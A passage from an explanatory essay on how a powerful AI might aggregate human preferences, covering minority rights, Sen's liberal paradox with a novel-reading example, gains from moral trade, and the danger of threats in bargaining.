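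The asymmetry is less clear in practice. A majority that benefits from ruling a minority may never choose to give it a sphere of its own, and the minority can't correct that mistake once it has lost its vote. Starting collectively keeps more options open for humanity as a whole, but not necessarily for the minority.

When a correspondent with libertarian views raised this worry, Yudkowsky replied that the AI has nothing to consult about inalienable rights except what people believe about them. He guessed that humanity would eventually write a bill of rights, but he wouldn't put one into the first procedure. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. But leaving them all out is also risky, because people might need some of those rights before humanity writes them down.

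### A say over one's own life

A narrower criticism is that each person needs a say over other people's wishes about her. On this view, people can share decisions about the galaxies, but a stranger's wish about someone else's life should not be treated like any other wish. Suppose that nine people believe heretics deserve punishment, and that Fred is a heretic. On normalised scales, each of the nine gains 0.2 if the AI punishes him, and he loses 1. The total gain of 1.8 exceeds his loss, so an AI that adds up everyone's scores will punish him. Extrapolation might remove the wish to punish heretics, but Fred would be safe only if it did.

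If Fred could veto wishes about how he is treated, he would be safe whatever the others wanted. But it is hard to decide which wishes are about him. A law against hunting concerns the hunter, but it also concerns people who care about the animals. If Fred wants to marry Anna and she doesn't want to marry him, his wish concerns them both, though most people would readily give Anna the veto.

A group can lack a best future even when it is clear who decides what. Amartya Sen showed this in 1970 with an example about a shocking novel. Fred, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like Anna to read it. Anna would most like Fred to read it, would next like to read it herself, and would least like nobody to read it. If Fred decides whether he reads it, nobody reading it beats Fred reading it. If Anna decides whether she reads it, Anna reading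 it beats nobody reading it. But Fred reading it beats Anna reading it, because both of them prefer it. Each of the three outcomes therefore loses to another, even though Fred and Anna each have a consistent ranking.

### Gains from trade

Fred and Anna could escape Sen's circle by agreeing that he will read the novel and she won't. A right that people can trade away causes less trouble than one they must always use, at least if nobody forces them into the trade.

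Forethought sees much more room for such deals. In one of its examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops littering. Both then think the world has improved, though neither has changed their moral views. A powerful AI could find many more such deals, make them easy to arrange and ensure that people keep their promises.

The largest gains come when one use of resources serves two sets of values. Suppose Fred wants as much bliss as possible, Anna wants as much wisdom as possible, and each controls 6 units of resources. If they use their resources separately, each gets 6 units' worth of value. If they pool all 12 units to create a society of people who are both blissful and wise, and each considers it 90 per cent as good as a society designed for them alone, each gets 10.8. If each considers it only 40 per cent as good, each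 gets 4.8, so they should keep their resources separate.

Forethought doubts that there will be many uses like this for people who always want more resources and have very specific ideas about how to use them. Agreeing on what matters may not help either. Two people who both want the universe filled with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

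The timing of a deal matters too. Like Fred, many people may be content with a small share while they are poor and become much harder to satisfy once they are rich. An early deal could therefore satisfy many people with small shares, but it might bind them to terms they would have refused later.

Threats could destroy much of the gain. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he is worse off than if she had never existed. Forethought warns that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could cancel most of the future's value. Preventing threats would then be worth considerable sacrifice.

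Trade also can't determine what people should start with. The reader who commented on Arbital's page listed several possible rules: equal shares for everyone alive now, shares in proportion to people's present influence, or shares for everyone who has ever lived. Each rule would lead to different bargains, even if every later trade were voluntary and made both sides better off.
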